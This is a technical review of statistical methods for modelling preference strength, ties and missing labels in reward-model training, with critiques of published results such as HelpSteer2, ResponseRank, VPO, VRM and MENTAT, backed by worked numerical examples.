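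In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with margin and weighted versions, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2-Preference. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, 93.0 with margins and 93.7 with weights. An extrapolation step then raised the weighted model's score to 94.1, the best result on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

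Wang and colleagues conclude that training should account for preference strength, but their results support weighting more than margins. In the first comparison, weighting raised scores on safety and difficult chat prompts but lowered them on reasoning. The benefit was also hard to see in the language models they trained with DPO. The three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of responses to difficult prompts, each with a margin of error of about 3 points.

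### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the reward model. They use HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, so the cumulative model needs six thresholds, or three if the positive and negative sides mirror each other. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded grade. An alternative "all-threshold" loss adds a penalty for every threshold that d falls on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes increase the loss more.

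The researchers prove that this training has no finite solution if every d in the training data falls in the correct interval. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps each d in its interval and makes the grades seem more certain, so the loss falls, and each further doubling lowers it again. The same problem arises with the consistent annotator, because larger numbers have the same effect as smaller errors. The researchers limit this growth by penalizing large thresholds, so the size of d in the finished model depends partly on the size of the penalty.

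They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on each dataset, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and distracting differences in style. The table shows the average results for the six reward models trained with each method.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
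| Learned thresholds, mirrored | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, not mirrored | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Mirrored thresholds did best on average and had the top score in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues take their advantage over independent thresholds as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but chance is a simpler explanation. The independent version adds only three numbers to a model with billions, and can learn mirrored thresholds if they fit best, so a true drop of 3.4 points on RewardBench would be surprising. Each result also comes from a single training run. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model 30 times on other data, starting from a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and its RewardBench scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Averaging six models reduces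 this noise, but a lead of 1.7 points over weights could still be chance.

The researchers also report that, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2, their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. The average reward difference in those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which they describe as an 87% reduction in severity. The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but the drop in severity could partly be an effect of scale, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps rewards small. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would divide the average difference by ten without changing which errors it makes.

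Predicting the grades themselves is a more direct test of strength. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model with mirrored thresholds predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also tested models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, adding thresholds after training. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time and came within one grade 48.7% of the time. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the model with mirrored thresholds was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one grade about 85% of the time.

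Those alternatives are weaker than they should be. In the full HelpSteer2-Preference data, about 22% of pairs have a grade of zero and another 33% have a grade of −1 or 1. If the test pairs are similar, always guessing zero would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time, better than every model with added thresholds. The researchers fitted the added thresholds to the same pairs they used to train the reward models. Reward differences tend to be larger on training pairs, so these thresholds may be too wide for new pairs. Fitting them to held-out pairs would have made the comparison fairer. The model with learned thresholds does beat the constant guess, so it captured some information about preference strength.

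The model also assumes that a middle grade in HelpSteer2 means what Afsharrad and colleagues say it does, that the annotator found the responses about equal or was unsure, but the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had no such option. Afsharrad and colleagues use 9,125 pairs, the same number Wang and colleagues had before they removed the pairs graded zero, so the middle grade probably consists of pairs that drew slight preferences in both directions. A pair like the car ban would not end up there, because Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if the three most similar annotator answers were far apart, and recorded a strong preference if three annotators strongly favoured the same side.

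### Whether grades are reliable

If grades measure strength, people should repeat their "much better" judgments more often than their "slightly better" ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

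| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish that there is a real difference. Its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 points, and would probably be wider if it accounted for each person having judged several pairs. The rate for "slightly better" is consistent with chance.

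The rates also give a rough estimate of d. If a person picks one side with probability p each time, they pick the same side twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 73.9% then implies p = 0.85 and d = 1.7, while 58.6% implies p = 0.71 and d = 0.9. These figures assume that all pairs with the same grade are alike and ignore the option of answering "about the same" the second time. Opinions can also change in three days, which would lower the repeat rate even without errors of perception. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on ordinary training data.

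Because the rate for slight preferences was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on their 291 "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close comparisons where a measure of strength would be most useful.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response separately before grading the pair, and the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Among strong preferences, 93.4% came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points on a five-point scale. But the annotators had just given those ratings, so these figures only show consistency within one sitting. Agreement between annotators on direction and strength was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying answers and pairs whose grades averaged zero, but removing disagreement would raise agreement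 whether or not the grades were meaningful.

### Response times and agreement

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, infers preference strength from information other than the choice itself. People often decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so a short response time may indicate a larger d. But some annotators are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length. It uses only the order of the times, so it needs no formula for converting seconds into reward.

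Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Each comparison's score is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. Training maximizes the probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next item with probability proportional to e raised to its score.

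Suppose the faster of two comparisons has a reward difference of 1.7 and the slower has 0.5. The probability of ranking the faster one first is e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1), or 0.67. The slower one must then rank above the artificial item, which has probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or 0.62. The probability of the full ranking is the product, 0.42. If the order of the response times were reversed, the same rewards would give the observed ranking a probability of only 0.17, so training would change the rewards. When a group has a single comparison, it is ranked only against the artificial item, and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

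The researchers first used simulated annotators, whose true reward differences they knew, and measured how well the sizes of the estimated differences correlated with the true ones. Bradley–Terry scored 0.50 to 0.53, so choices alone recovered some information about strength. ResponseRank scored 0.67 and 0.68 in two simulations and 0.56 in a third, where response times were noisier. Ranking all the response times together, without allowing for annotators' different speeds, scored 0.33 to 0.42, which was worse than ignoring response times.

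Real response times did not help when the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref. This dataset records how long each annotation took, whether the preference was slight or clear, and the answers of four annotators. The table shows average scores over 30 training runs. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Source of the ranking | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
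|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Random order | 76.3% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement among annotators | 80.0% | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time was no better than ranking at random. MultiPref's response times include the time annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying their preferences. The ranking might be better if only the choice were timed.

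Using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. There were only two grades, and slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different grade and contributed only an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The result is therefore weak evidence against using grades.

Using annotator agreement gave the clearest gain, 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, and matched the final Bradley–Terry score there with about 30% fewer pairs. It did not save human effort, though, because each pair's agreement score came from four annotators, while the Bradley–Terry model was trained on only one of their answers. Training Bradley–Terry on all four answers would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking method and how much from the extra votes.

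ResponseRank also discards ties, which made up 26% of the MultiPref annotations. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future versions could use ties as signs of a small difference.

The agreement score combines how strongly each annotator prefers a response with how much the annotators agree. A clear preference counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, with votes for the other response counted as negative. The score is the sum of the four votes divided by four. Four annotators who slightly prefer the corrected cover letter would give a score of 0.5, the same as three clear preferences against one.

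## Bayesian models of preference strength

Most of the methods above give a single estimate of the preference strength d for each pair. A Bayesian model gives a posterior over d, which also shows how uncertain that estimate is. The posterior can therefore distinguish two responses that many people judged equal from two that nobody has compared, even though the best single estimate of d is zero in both cases.

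### A model with three values of d

Suppose d can only be −2, 0 or 2, each with a prior probability of 1/3, and annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model of ties with ν = 3. The likelihoods are:

| Value of d | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If the first annotator calls a tie, multiplying each prior probability by the number in the "Tie" column and rescaling gives a posterior probability of 0.50 for d = 0 and 0.25 for each of the other two values. If a second annotator also calls a tie, the probability that d = 0 rises to 0.67.

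To predict the next answer, the model averages the likelihoods, weighting each value of d by its posterior probability. After one tie, the chance of another is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.37.

| Record so far | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 | Next answer: first | Next answer: tie | Next answer: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing label | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
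| One tie | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Two ties | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| First preferred | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The first row assumes ignorable missingness, which means that an analyst can leave out the reason the label is missing without biasing the result.

A missing label and a tie both leave even odds between the two responses, but only the tie is evidence about preference strength. The two cases therefore lead to different estimates after another annotator answers. If that annotator prefers the first response, the probability that d = 2 rises to 0.71 after a missing label, but only to 0.40 after two ties.

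One tie is fairly weak evidence that two responses are equal, because equal responses are only about twice as likely to tie as responses two units apart. It is weaker still if annotators call ties very readily. With ν = 12.8, the smallest value that could produce *PRIMEAPE*'s tie rates for safety, one tie would raise the probability that d = 0 to only 0.41.

### Turning votes into soft labels

If annotators must choose a side, one can replace d with the share of people who would prefer the first response. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone votes, and k of n votes go to the first response, the posterior is a beta distribution with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2).

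| Votes | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one more vote for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 6–6 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Twelve evenly split votes are good evidence that opinion is divided or that the responses are close. A thirteenth vote barely changes the estimate of preference strength, whereas the first vote changes it a great deal.

*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) uses the posterior mean as a soft label for training. Its prior acts like c extra votes for each response, so the label for the first response is (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c), where v₁ and v₂ are the actual votes. Setting c = 1 gives the uniform prior above. The paper illustrates the method with Reddit comments.

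| Votes | Soft label | d for that label |
|---|---|---|
| 101–9 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 15–14 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 14–9 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Plain DPO would use a label of 1 for all three pairs. VPO's labels are more sensible, but they keep only the mean of the posterior. Votes of 0–0 and 6–6 both give 0.50, and votes of 1–0 and 19–9 both give 0.67, so training gives a pair with one vote the same weight as a pair with 28. Cho and colleagues considered drawing a random value from the posterior at each training step, but chose the mean because it is more stable. Random draws would not solve this problem, because the average loss over the draws equals the loss for the mean. To use the width of the posterior, a developer could give more weight to pairs with more votes.

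The method also assumes that each vote is a choice between the two responses, which isn't true of either dataset in the experiments. Reddit users vote on comments separately, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. A score of 15 could come from 14 upvotes, or from 500 upvotes and 486 downvotes. For UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues set each response's number of votes to 2 raised to the power of GPT-4's quality score. Scores of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes, so two ratings from one model count as 384 independent votes and give a label of 0.67 with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

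Cho and colleagues trained two language models on the Reddit data and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their responses with those of the same models before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the trained model's response on 805 general prompts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Labels | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every pair (plain DPO) | 55.9% | 32.7% |
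| 0.7 for every pair | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| VPO | 57.1% | 55.4% |

For LLaMA, a constant label of 0.7, which ignores the vote counts, produced most of the improvement over plain DPO. VPO beat the better alternative by 1.2 points for Pythia and 3.3 for LLaMA, so the results only weakly support using the number of votes.

### Predicting pairs that nobody compared

A model that treats each pair separately learns nothing about pairs without votes. Gaussian process models can predict preferences for such pairs by assuming that similar items have similar rewards. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt, 2018) presents one that accepts ties, intended for problems such as tuning a driverless car. A passenger can't easily measure comfort, but can say which of two rides is more comfortable or that they are equally comfortable.

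The model represents each item as a list of numbers, such as the car's settings. The prior is a joint normal distribution over the rewards of all items, and the correlation between two rewards depends on how far apart the items are. The correlation is 1 for items with identical settings. For a single setting, it falls to 0.61 at a distance of one "length scale" and to 0.01 at three. The model estimates a length scale for each setting, so it can learn that comfort changes quickly with one setting and slowly with another. The likelihood is Rao and Kupper's, so a tie is evidence that two rewards are close.

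Suppose each reward has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people's answers have established that A's reward is 1 and B's is −1. Nobody has compared C with anything, but its reward has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and almost none with B's. C's predicted reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. The model therefore predicts that C's reward is 1.8 higher than B's, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For an item unlike either A or B, the prediction stays at the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. In practice, the rewards of A and B would also be uncertain, which would make the predictions about C less certain.

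The exact posterior is too difficult to compute, so Dewancker and colleagues use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior as closely as possible. They use a separate normal distribution for each reward, which loses some of the information in a tie. A tie suggests that two rewards are close but not whether both are high or both are low, so the exact posterior has a positive correlation between them that separate distributions can't represent. Suppose two independent rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, and a tie is as informative as measuring the difference d to be 0 with an error of 1. The tie should reduce the standard deviation of d from 1.41 to 0.82, but the approximation reduces it only to 1.00.

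The evidence for these models comes mainly from simulations. In Dewancker and colleagues' tests, a program compared pairs of points on a known function and called a tie if their values differed by no more than a set tolerance. The model used these answers to search for the function's lowest point, and did better than random search at tolerances of both 0.001 and 0.1. In *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork*, McCourt and Dewancker (2019) tried a wider range of tolerances on one function. The search stalled when the tolerance was large but approached the lowest point when it was below 0.1, though the smallest tolerance was not consistently the best. A moderate number of ties therefore seems to do little harm, even though the researchers fixed the tie parameter at 1.1 for every tolerance.

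McCourt and Dewancker also asked people to choose between colourings of an abstract image, which exposed problems that the simulations could not. One participant said they chose some images to steer the system towards better ones later, rather than because they looked better. The likelihood assumes that people answer according to reward, so the model would wrongly count these choices as evidence that the images looked better. Other participants wanted to know what colours were available, and their standards may have changed as they saw more examples.

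Applying the same method to chatbot responses would require a numerical description in which similar texts have similar rewards. This assumption would fail for many texts, because changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Variational reward models

Neural reward models can also predict preferences between responses that nobody compared, but they ordinarily give each response a single reward. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces parts of the reward calculation with probability distributions. Its model assumes that people first decide which qualities matter for a prompt, such as safety or helpfulness, and then assess how well each response does.

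For each prompt, VRM's neural network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over sets of weights that sum to one and represent the importance of each quality. For each response, it outputs normal distributions over numbers, called features, that describe the response's content. During training, the program draws one set of weights and features at random, uses them to compute the two rewards, and calculates the Bradley–Terry loss. It then adds a penalty that grows as the distributions move away from their priors. For a feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 2 log σ − 1). This is zero when the feature matches its prior (μ = 0, σ = 1) and 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.

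Drawing many sets of weights and features for one pair would produce a range of values for d. This range doesn't measure the uncertainty that remains after people have voted on the pair, because the distributions depend only on the text of the prompt and responses, and training produces one best setting of the network rather than a posterior over settings. Once trained, VRM calculates the range in the same way for a pair with no votes and a pair with twelve. VRM also has no tie outcome, so it can't learn from declared ties.

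The researchers trained VRM on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores instead of human judgments. VRM's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions was 85.4%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy in the other three categories was between 1.2 and 3.1 points higher. These gains are useful, but they do not show whether VRM measures uncertainty correctly.

The researchers also prove an upper bound on VRM's error rate and argue that it becomes tight with enough training data. This doesn't follow from the formula, which adds up the penalties for all N training pairs and divides by about 2N. The penalties therefore add about half their average to the bound, and this amount doesn't shrink as N grows unless the average does. With an average penalty of 2, the bound is above 100%.

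### The prior when labels are few

Suppose five annotators compare two responses and all prefer the first. The maximum likelihood estimate is that 100% of people would prefer it. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 6/7, or 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The prior acts like one extra vote for each side, which matters a lot after five votes but hardly at all after 500.

The prior protects less if a developer keeps only the most probable value in the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate for a 5–0 vote is still 100%. In the three-value model, the most probable value after one win is d = 2, which implies a 4% chance that the next annotator prefers the second response. Averaging over the whole posterior gives 12%.

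*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) compares the two approaches for a method in which people use blank cards to show preference strength. A person sorts a few items from worst to best and puts more cards between neighbours that are further apart in value. The model assumes that each item's value is a weighted sum of its features. It relates the differences in value to the number of cards through a cumulative model like the one for graded answers.

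One version of the method draws many samples from the posterior. If one item ranks above another in 800 of 1,000 samples, this version gives an 80% probability that it is better. The other version finds the MAP estimate and is much faster, but produces only one ranking.

Sampling and MAP estimation also need different priors. For sampling, Grillo and Zappalà recommend a prior that peaks at a weight of zero and has a mean of 1, so every weight averages 1 before any answers arrive. The MAP estimate under the same prior would be zero for every weight, making all items equal, so for MAP estimation they recommend a prior that peaks at 1.

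In simulations, using the number of cards as well as the order improved the estimates. But if someone places two items on the same level, the model records no observation of the gap between them. If they place every item on one level, the session adds nothing to the likelihood. The model therefore treats a declared tie much like a missing label, and loses the evidence that the values are close.

### The MENTAT psychiatric dataset

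*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduces MENTAT, a set of 203 questions about psychiatric care for testing language models. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about the answers to 57 of the questions, which cover triage and documentation. One of these asks how a psychiatrist should respond when a patient waves to them at the gym. The researchers wanted soft labels that would reflect this disagreement.

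Eight clinicians provided 657 annotations, an average of 11.5 per question. For each annotation, a clinician rated five possible answers separately on sliders from 0 to 100. With only eight clinicians, at least 201 annotations must have come from someone who had already rated the same question. These repeats are not independent opinions, though they could help measure how consistent each clinician is.

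The researchers converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons. Five ratings produce up to ten comparisons, but equal ratings produce none. For example, ratings of 90, 61, 60, 0 and 0 produce nine comparisons, and the preference for 61 over 60 counts as much as the preference for 90 over 0. A clinician who considered two answers equally good would probably leave the sliders a point or two apart, which the conversion would record as a preference. Exact ties are more likely at the ends of the scale, and the conversion discards them as if the clinician had never compared the two answers. The advantage of the conversion is that it removes differences in how people use the scale, so a clinician whose ratings all fall between 40 and 60 has as much influence as one who uses the full range.

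The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an offset γ and a slope α for each clinician:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γ + α·d)))

Here d is the reward of answer i minus the reward of answer j. A larger slope means that the clinician separates the answers more consistently. Doubling every slope and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers penalized slopes that differed from 1. They also penalized offsets that differed from 0, and limited slopes to between 0.5 and 2 and offsets to between −3 and 3.

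These penalties are equivalent to normal priors on the slopes and offsets, but the fit returns a MAP estimate, not a posterior. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting probabilities do not reflect uncertainty in the estimates. The penalties don't apply to the rewards, so if every clinician rated one answer above the other four, the fit would keep improving as that answer's reward grew, and its soft label would approach 1 however few clinicians had judged the question.

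Lamparth (2026) mentions bootstrap resampling in conference slides as the project's way of estimating uncertainty. Applying it to the labels would mean repeatedly sampling the annotations with replacement and refitting the model each time. This is a reasonable substitute for a posterior when clinicians disagree. But when they are unanimous, every sample is unanimous too, so the bootstrap would show no uncertainty even with only five annotations.

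The offset creates a more serious problem. Equal ratings produce no comparisons, so either i or j must win, and the two probabilities should sum to one. With a slope of 1, the formula gives:

| d | Offset | i preferred to j | j preferred to i | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

A negative offset would make sense in a model with ties. It would act as Rao and Kupper's threshold, and the remaining 0.46 in the last row would be the probability of a tie. With a positive offset, the probability of a tie would be negative. Lamparth and colleagues found positive offsets for all the clinicians.

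They interpret this as a tendency to prefer one answer over all the others. But the formula adds the same offset to every pair, so the offset can't identify a favourite. The positive offsets may instead come from the order in which the program lists the two answers in each pair. If it always lists the higher-rated answer as i, then i wins every comparison, and a larger offset makes all the results more probable, whatever the clinicians think. Only the penalty and the upper limit would stop the offset from growing. If the program lists the answers in a fixed order, the offset measures a preference for answers that come earlier in the data file. That preference has no clinical meaning because the researchers randomized the order on screen.

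The offset could still affect the labels, even though the researchers leave it out when they convert the fitted rewards into final probabilities. Suppose one answer beats another in 8 of 10 comparisons and the program lists winners first. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give the better answer a probability of 0.80. The fitted rewards would give it 0.72 with an offset of 1 and 0.67 with an offset of 3. The researchers wanted to smooth the labels, but the amount of smoothing would depend partly on a penalty they chose.

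They explain in an appendix on model choice that Bradley–Terry models are standard for human preferences, and that adding parameters for each clinician reduces the risk of overfitting separate models to each question. They also want to preserve differences in how clinicians break ties, but the model can learn little about these differences because the conversion removed the equal ratings. A Rao–Kupper likelihood would have used those ratings as evidence, and a cumulative model could also have used the size of the gaps between ratings.

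To check the model, the researchers looked at where it ranked the answer each question's author considered best. The model with offsets and slopes always ranked this answer in the top three, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it last. This gives some support to the more complex model, though the researchers call the measure imperfect. The teams that wrote and rated the questions overlapped, and a ranking doesn't test whether the probabilities are right.

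### Calibration on held-out human labels

A model's predictions are calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted answers occur. Suppose a model gives a 37% probability of a tie to each of 400 comparisons that the developers kept out of training. If it is calibrated, annotators should mark about 148 of them as ties, though chance variation would usually put the count anywhere from about 129 to 167. A count of 220 would mean that the model underestimates ties. Developers should test ties separately, because a model can predict the odds between the two responses correctly and still get the tie rate wrong.

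The choice of held-out data determines what the test measures. If developers hold out random votes, votes on the same pair can end up in both the training and test data, so the test mainly measures predictions for pairs that people have already judged. To test predictions for new pairs, developers need to hold out whole prompts, and to test predictions for new people, they need to hold out annotators. For MENTAT, developers could fit the model without one clinician's ratings and then predict that clinician's comparisons. The positive offsets would be a problem in this test because they would make the predictions depend on which answer the program listed first.

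A model can be calibrated without distinguishing one pair from another, for example by giving every pair the overall rates of wins, ties and losses. So developers can also compute the training loss, −log P, on the held-out answers, where it is usually called log loss. In the three-value example, suppose one annotator prefers the first response and the next prefers the second. The MAP estimate gives the second annotator's answer a probability of 0.04, for a loss of 3.14, while the full posterior gives it 0.12, for a loss of 2.09. If the second annotator agreed with the first, the MAP estimate would have the lower loss, 0.34 compared with 0.57. If the model is correct, the full posterior has the lower loss on average, 0.94 compared with 1.01.

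Grillo and Zappalà prove that, with exact sampling, their model's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of weights and thresholds by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. The average excess loss per observation therefore approaches zero, even if people answer inconsistently. This doesn't ensure calibration, because even the best fixed weights may describe someone's preferences badly.

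### Sensitivity to the prior

Developers can check how much the prior matters by refitting the model with other reasonable priors. The table shows the probability that d = 2 in the three-value model, first with equal prior probabilities and then with a sceptical prior that gives d = 0 a probability of 0.8 and the other two values 0.1 each.

| Answers | Equal prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
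| None | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| One win for the first | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Five wins for the first | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The two priors lead to nearly the same conclusion after five wins, but after one win the equal prior suggests a strong preference while the sceptical prior still favours equality. Most training datasets have one label per pair, so the prior largely determines how strong each preference appears, unless the model also learns from similar pairs.

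Cho and colleagues tested this for VPO by training Pythia with different values of c. The win rate against the model before preference training was 49.1% for c = 0.3, 57.1% for c = 1, 53.1% for c = 10, 48.3% for c = 30 and 50.5% for c = 100. They conclude that c = 1 is best. But changing c from 0.3 to 1 has little effect on the labels. The label for a 14–9 vote goes from 0.61 to 0.60, and the label for a 3–1 vote only goes from 0.72 to 0.67. An eight-point improvement seems too large for such small changes, so some of it probably comes from differences between training runs. The 57.1% is also VPO's main result for Pythia on these prompts, so its reported performance comes from the same test in which c = 1 did best.

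## Why labels are missing, and when it matters

The Bayesian calculations above assumed that the reason for a missing label has nothing to do with the missing answer. If people who prefer one response skip more often than people who prefer the other, the remaining votes can favor the less preferred response, and collecting more of them won't help.

A comparison may be missing because the researcher never asked for it, or because the respondent didn't know the answer, was unwilling to give it or was tired (Hatzinger and Dittrich, 2011, *prefmod*). Statisticians sort such reasons into three cases, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

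| Case | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Neither the answers nor anything else in the data | A developer draws a random tenth of the possible pairs and shows annotators only those |
| Missing at random | Only information in the dataset | Annotators skip long responses more often, and the dataset includes each response's length |
| Missing not at random | The unseen answer itself | Visitors close the page when they dislike both responses |

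Despite the name, labels that are "missing at random" can still distort a simple count. Suppose chatbot A would win 70% of comparisons with short responses and 40% of those with long ones. With 100 comparisons of each kind, it would win 55% overall. If annotators answer 90 of the short comparisons and only 30 of the long ones, A wins 75 of the 120 answers, or 62.5%. An analyst who knows the lengths can recover the 55% by calculating the win rate for each length and averaging the two. Dropping the incomplete records is generally justified only when labels are missing completely at random, according to *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022).

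The developer can't make such an adjustment for visitors who close the page. If 30 of 100 visitors would have voted "both are bad" and 20 of them leave, the recorded rate is 10 of 80, or 12.5%, instead of 30%. But the split between A and B among the other votes is still correct, so how much the missing votes matter depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

Labels can also go missing because of how the responses rank. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) models people who have a full ranking in mind but reveal only some positions in it. Suppose annotators rank three responses and report only the order of their top two. If A is twice as strong as each of B and C, it should beat B at odds of 2 to 1. But under the Plackett–Luce model, A comes first and B second in 1/4 of rankings, and the reverse happens in 1/6, so the reported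 odds are only 1.5 to 1 and the Bradley–Terry estimate of d is 0.41 instead of 0.69.

### When one can ignore the reason

The likelihood of an incomplete record is a sum over every possible set of missing answers. Each term is the probability of all the answers, observed and missing, times the probability of those gaps given the answers. If labels are missing at random, the probability of the gaps is the same for every possible set of missing answers, so it factors out of the sum. This leaves the ordinary likelihood of the observed answers times a number that doesn't depend on the rewards, and normalizing the posterior cancels that number.

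This argument needs a second condition, that people's tendency to skip carries no information about the rewards. Suppose annotators skip 40% of the pairs with d = 0 but only 10% of those with d = −2 or 2. In the three-value model with equal prior probabilities, a single skip then raises the probability that d = 0 from 0.33 to 0.67, as much as two declared ties did. An analyst who ignored the skip would lose that evidence. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes that the two conditions together are sufficient but not necessary for ignorable missingness.

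Rubin's definition also applies to the data in hand, so the same skipping habits can meet it in one dataset and not in another, as *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) notes. If only A's supporters ever skip, a batch in which none of them happens to skip has no missing answers and so meets the definition. Meeting it is enough for Bayesian inference, but claims about how a method performs over repeated samples need a stronger version, which *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) calls "everywhere" missing at random because it must hold for every dataset that could have arisen.

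### A majority that disappears

Suppose 100 annotators see the same pair. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B, but half of A's supporters skip the question, while only a tenth of B's do.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Skip | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Answer | 30 | 36 | 66 |

A gets 30 of the 66 votes, or 45%. The true reward difference is log(60/40), or 0.41, but the estimate from the votes is log(30/36), or −0.18, which has the wrong sign. More data would strengthen the wrong conclusion. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that most people prefer A is about 23% after these 66 votes, and it would fall to about 1% after 660 votes with the same split.

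Filling in missing votes at the observed rate preserves the error. If a developer assigns A the observed 45% of the 34 missing votes, A still has about 45 of 100 votes. The dataset also looks larger than it is, so the apparent standard error falls from 6.1 to 5.0 percentage points.

The votes limit A's possible share even without any assumption about the skippers. If all 34 preferred B, A's share would be 30%, and if all 34 preferred A, it would be 64%. The corresponding values of d are −0.85 and 0.58, so the votes alone don't show which response is better. The range is 34 points wide, the same as the share of missing answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains this general result.

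William Cochran used such worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to causal inference. The bounds are less useful for d than for shares, because d has no upper limit. If five annotators prefer A and a sixth skips, A's share is between 83% and 100%, but d could be any value from 1.61 up.

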